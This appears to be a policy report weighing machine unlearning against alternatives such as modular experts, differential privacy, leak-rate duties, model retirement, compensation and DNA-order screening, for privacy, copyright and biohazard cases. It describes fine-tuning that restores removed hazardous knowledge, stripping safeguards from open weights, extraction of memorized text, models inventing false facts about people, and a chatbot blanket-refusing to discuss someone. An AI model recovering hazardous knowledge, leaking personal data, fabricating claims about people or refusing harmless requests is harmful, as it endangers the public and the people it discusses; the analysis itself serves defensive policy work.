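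The guarantee has a gap when developers use an optional step that improves the router. This step adjusts the routing for all the experts together, so the settings for the remaining experts may still reflect one that was removed. A developer who removes an expert should repeat the step without that expert. This takes 5 billion tokens of public text, compared with the 50 billion tokens Shi and colleagues used to train each expert.

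An expert can also leak its training data while still attached. When the full model was given the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, it reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that had never trained on the collection. Shi and colleagues recommend extra protection for sensitive data.

FlexOlmo removes whole collections, which suits a newspaper whose license has expired. If one novelist wants to leave the creative-writing collection, the developer has to retrain the expert for that collection without the novelist's book. Retraining takes a twentieth as many tokens as training the public model did, but that is still far too much work for a single request.

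Roland and colleagues built removable modules for dangerous subjects but did not test how the later training that turns a model into a chatbot affects the separation. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* using REX, a method that works on already trained models. REX adds new experts, lets hazardous text change only those experts and the router, and trains the original experts to work without them. The developer then disconnects the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to scramble any hazardous knowledge that remains.

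On a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, this reduced the score on the WMDP biology questions to 32.4 percent. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the score rose to 42.8 percent. The score of a version treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2.

This is a strong result for a developer that wants a full version for vetted laboratories and a reduced one for everyone else, but it is weaker evidence about attackers. In REX, the developer reattaches the hazardous experts during fine-tuning, where they can absorb much of the knowledge that the training brings back, and removes them again before release. Someone who downloads and retrains the public version has no such experts to remove. REX also passes the test of failed unlearning only in part, because the knowledge began in the original experts and has to fade from them.

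### Facts kept outside the weights

Sensitive facts can be kept in a searchable store that a model consults when it answers. A company that runs a chatbot for finding dentists could keep Edda's address in an ordinary database. Deleting the address takes one command, and so does correcting it when she moves. The CNIL notes that people can exercise their rights over such a store directly, and that they should send their requests to whoever added the store to the system.

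*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) applies the same idea to what a chatbot learns about its users. Its design keeps everything specific to one user in a separate file, which the operator can delete without touching the shared model. This guarantees erasure only if no user's information ever enters the shared parts of the system. If a company also trains the shared model on users' conversations, deleting the file would leave some of the information behind.

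These designs pass the test because deletion never requires changing the model's weights. The operator pays for storage and for a search for each question. These designs cannot help with facts the model has already learned from the web, and they work badly for anything broader than a fact, such as a novelist's style or general skill in virology.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one piece of text. During training, the software caps how far each piece can move the weights, then adds random noise. If $D$ is the training data and $D'$ is the same data without one piece, the training procedure $A$ must satisfy, for every set $R$ of possible models,

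$$\Pr[A(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in R] + \delta$$

and the same with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. This is almost the definition of approximate unlearning, with the difference that the developer does nothing after training. The finished model is already close to one that never processed Edda's page. Bogen and colleagues note that some people therefore consider unlearning unnecessary for such models.

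*VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's test of differential privacy, then the largest on an openly available language model. The model has 1 billion weights and an $\varepsilon$ of 2, so one piece of training text can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance $\delta$. The team tested roughly a million samples of training text and detected no memorization, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. However, the samples were random, and attacks aimed at particular texts have since extracted a little memorized material.

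Copies weaken the guarantee, because it covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts each repetition separately. For a text that appears in $k$ sequences, the limit becomes

$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$ and seven copies, that is about 1.2 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. VaultGemma's training data included some documents up to seven times. A phone number printed in many directories therefore gets much less protection than a private letter that appears once.

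The protection makes the model less capable for everyone who uses it. VaultGemma answered 11 percent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for a similar model trained without the technique. The VaultGemma team estimates that it is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a drawback that matters more to people like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. The table shows the percentage of its claims that an automated check judged correct.

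| Fine-tuning | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| With $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| With $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The differences are small, and one of them (for AI articles with $\varepsilon = 16$) could be due to chance. But human checkers found the same pattern, and the gap was wider for VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy throughout. The noise spreads probability over more possible words, so the model makes up missing details instead of leaving them out. A developer that used differential privacy to protect Edda's address might end up with a chatbot that gives a false one.

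### Output duties with a measured failure rate

A law can also regulate what a chatbot reveals and let the company choose how to comply. German courts already do this for individual statements. A general rule could cap the rate of leaks, require outside testers to measure the rate, and give the company a deadline for fixing each reported leak.

The deadline for fixing a leak matters as much as the leak rate. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 questions a day about Edda and reveals her home number in a fifth of its answers, or twice a day. After she reports the problem, a seven-day deadline allows about 14 more leaks, while a one-day deadline allows about two.

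Testers would measure the rate by asking many questions about people who have requested protection. If they find three leaks in 100,000 randomly chosen questions, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 8 in 100,000. They should also report results for each person, because the average can be low even if one person's number leaks constantly. Someone other than the operator should do the measuring, because outsiders cannot check figures like those OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators.

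A company could meet a leak limit by having its system refuse to discuss anyone at all, much as ChatGPT once refused to discuss "David Mayer." The rule therefore needs a second limit, on how often the system blocks harmless answers. The operator pays for the testing and the staff who handle reports, while other users miss some answers they should have received.

Such a duty passes the test for hosted systems because a filter can satisfy it without changing the weights. It won't stop a determined attacker with a new jailbreak, and it has no effect on someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

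### Scheduled retraining and retirement

Developers replace their models anyway, so a law could require them to clear pending requests each time. The CNIL already allows developers to collect requests for a periodic retraining. If a developer fixes its training data every $T$ months and then needs $L$ months to train and release the model, a request that arrives at a random time waits on average

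$$\frac{T}{2} + L$$

If a model is updated yearly and each update takes six months to train, a person waits a year on average and 18 months at most. Both waits exceed the GDPR's deadline for answering a request, so the person needs a filter in the meantime.

Meeting removal requests can add little cost if the developer was going to train a new model anyway, because it pays only for finding and removing the data. If it retrains only to clear requests, a $100 million training run that clears 10,000 of them costs $10,000 per request.

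Gray and Smith report a serious objection to batching. As a family of models matures, developers may release new ones less often, or keep updating an old base model instead of starting again. Requests would then wait indefinitely. A rule could prevent this by setting a maximum age for the training data of any model in service, including models built on an older one. It should also cover new models trained on an old model's answers, because those answers can carry private details into the new model.

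OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and did not build its current models on them, which shows that retiring a model is practical for a large company. Music companies have also had models retired through settlements. Once weights are published, though, a developer can do little more than ask people to stop using them. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that open models could include an update mechanism like ordinary software's, but they list limited enforcement and bandwidth among the obstacles. They also cite Meta's count of more than a billion downloads of its Llama models.

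This design works even if removal stays unreliable because it replaces weights instead of repairing them. It still depends on finding the right data, and near-duplicates are easy to miss.

### Payment in place of removal

At the roundtable, one expert suggested compensating or crediting people for their data as an alternative to unlearning. Payment works even if removal is unreliable, because the owner gets the money whatever the model retains. Payment can take three forms.

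Licensing lets the owner agree on a price beforehand or refuse. The royalty society GEMA wants this arrangement with OpenAI. Licenses suit large catalogs, but negotiating with millions of individual authors would cost more than many of their works would earn.

A levy avoids the negotiations. Germany and several other European countries already charge one on devices that people use for copying, and collecting societies distribute the money to authors. Money from a similar levy on AI companies would reach authors who never find out that a developer used their work. The shares could be tiny, though. A levy of 2 percent on $10 billion of revenue would raise $200 million, or $20 each for 10 million works. By comparison, Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 per book.

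Damages apply after the fact. In the United States, a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each registered work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Whether this deters a company depends on its chance of getting caught. If $q$ is the probability that an owner discovers and proves the use, and $C$ is the price of a license, infringing is the cheaper choice unless the damages $F$ satisfy

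$$qF > C$$

If a license costs $500 and owners can prove one use in ten, damages have to exceed $5,000 per proven use to make licensing cheaper than unlicensed use. Good training records make proof easier, so smaller awards would be enough.

The developer pays in each case and may pass the cost on to customers. Payment doesn't satisfy anyone who wanted to refuse, and it is a poor substitute for privacy. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm from unlawful processing, but money doesn't make a home address secret again, and a standard price for exposing people would let rich companies treat such exposure as a business expense.

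### Reasonable effort, with disclosure

Bogen and colleagues propose judging companies by whether they took reasonable steps rather than by whether the result is perfect. The CNIL's guidance adds a useful recommendation that a developer who cannot rule out that a model has memorized someone's data should tell that person. Edda would then know that the developer had applied a filter rather than deleted her data, and could decide whether to complain.

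One objection is that this standard excuses weak effort. A company that kept no index of its training data can argue that a search would be unreasonable. If no competitor does better, it can also cite normal industry practice. Grasshoff and colleagues see a similar danger in letting developers say that they cannot identify a person in a model.

In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for not equipping them with working radios, although most tugs did not carry them. The judges reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to AI by judging a developer's efforts from the time it assembled its data. If the developer could have kept an index, saved a checkpoint or trained a separate module but did not, the resulting difficulty of removal would not count in its favor.

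The regulator should also set a minimum for companies, such as excluding the person's data from the next training run, using a tested filter until then, and keeping a record of both. It should reopen old refusals as techniques improve, and the CNIL has warned companies to expect this.

Whether an effort standard still works when removal is unreliable depends on what counts as effort. If a company can meet the standard by running an unlearning method and reporting a good benchmark score, nobody is protected when the method fails. If the standard requires at least a filter and the exclusion of the data from the next model's training, people still get some protection. The company pays for these measures, and the person requesting removal bears the remaining risk.

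### Controls on access and outside the model

Hazards need different rules, because a single successful misuse may do enormous harm. A company that hosts its model can check who is using it, watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can also release a new model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and switch on removable modules only for vetted users.

None of this requires removing knowledge from a model. The developer pays for vetting and monitoring, and legitimate researchers face delays and refusals, which most affect those at small, little-known institutions. Hosted access fails if someone steals the weights or a vetted user's password.

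For open weights, a law could make release depend on what a model can do after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it. Such a rule assumes that the safeguards will fail, so it doesn't depend on reliable unlearning. It can still go wrong if the testers are less skilled than later attackers, or if the limit on what the model can do is too generous. It also binds only developers within the law's reach, and a developer in another country may release a comparable model a few months later.

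Other controls act outside the model. Someone who has learned from a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus still needs the materials. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A law could require every supplier to do so. This screening protects people whether the instructions came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

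The burden of screening falls on suppliers and their customers, mostly as slower orders and some false alarms. Screening fails when a supplier ignores the rules, when laboratories make DNA with their own machines, or when an altered sequence no longer resembles the listed one. It also covers only one route to one kind of weapon. Cyberattacks need no laboratory supplies, so the closest equivalent for them is to repair vulnerable software quickly.

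### Three requests

Suppose Edda asks a chatbot company to remove her home address. The company should block the address in its answers within days, stop its search tool from retrieving the page that lists it when someone asks about her, and have outsiders test both measures. It should tell her that the current model may still contain the address, and say when it will retire that model. It should also exclude the page and any copies it can find from the next training run.

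Even if unlearning fails completely, this still protects her from nearly everyone who uses that chatbot, but not from someone who runs an open-weight model trained on the same page. For open models, developers have to protect her before training, with a list of people to leave out of the data and filters that remove home addresses. Compensation is useful if a leak has already harmed her, but preventing the leak would presumably be better for her.

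A novelist first needs to know whether a developer used the book, so training records matter most. The right remedy then depends on what the novelist wants. A novelist who objects to lost income can license the book, preferably as part of a separable collection that the publisher can withdraw when the contract ends. Damages can compensate for past use.

A novelist who does not want any machine to use their book needs the right to refuse before training. If a model has already been trained on the book, the company should exclude it from the next model's training data and retire the old model by a fixed date. Until then, it should filter the old model's output and test the filter on altered passages as well as exact ones. Differential privacy is unlikely to help with a popular novel, because quotations and pirated copies weaken its guarantee. Even the strictest combination of these measures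 leaves reviews and plot summaries in the training data, and copyright law mostly allows that.

A biosecurity agency that wants to stop AI models from helping novices make biological weapons needs rules for every developer whose models might be capable enough, not just requests to remove particular documents. Filtering the training data is a good start, since it has held up better than unlearning in most tests. The agency should also require pre-release tests that assume the safeguards have been removed, keep the most capable biology models on controlled servers and make screening of DNA synthesis orders compulsory.

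Some rules that suit Edda's case would be dangerous for hazardous knowledge. A leak rate of 1 in 10,000 may be tolerable for a phone number, but an attacker who wants a missing step in a weapon can query the model 10,000 times. Retiring models every year cannot recall weights that have already been published. Compensation after the harm would be nearly useless because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, though compulsory insurance might make developers more careful.

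### Why unlearning research still deserves funding

Each of these rules leaves some people unprotected. Duties that apply before training come too late for existing models, and scheduled retraining can leave someone waiting for more than a year. An unlearning method that worked even moderately well would help in both cases and cost far less than training a new model.

It would also add a layer of protection. If a safeguard in the model stops a share $a$ of dangerous attempts, and a control outside it stops a share $b$ of the rest, the share that gets through is

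$$(1-a)(1-b)$$

If outside controls stop 90 percent of misuse attempts and the model has no working safeguard, 10 percent get through. A safeguard that stops half of those would reduce this to 5 percent. This calculation overstates the protection against skilled attackers, who are likely to get past both, but many people who misuse AI are not skilled.

Research on unlearning has also produced much of the evidence against it. Without relearning tests and controls, regulators might have accepted the first good benchmark scores as proof that unlearning worked. A public funder could pay for control models that never trained on the targeted material, which are too expensive for most universities, and for independent teams to attack new methods. Companies have less reason to fund research that could show their own products are defective.

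Bogen and colleagues doubted in 2024 that technical methods would improve much soon. REX is some evidence that they were too pessimistic about removing broad subjects. Training a new model to copy an unlearned one has also given promising results. Neither would help much with Edda's request. A funder interested in privacy should support work on finding one person's data in a model, since a developer has to find the data before any method can remove it.
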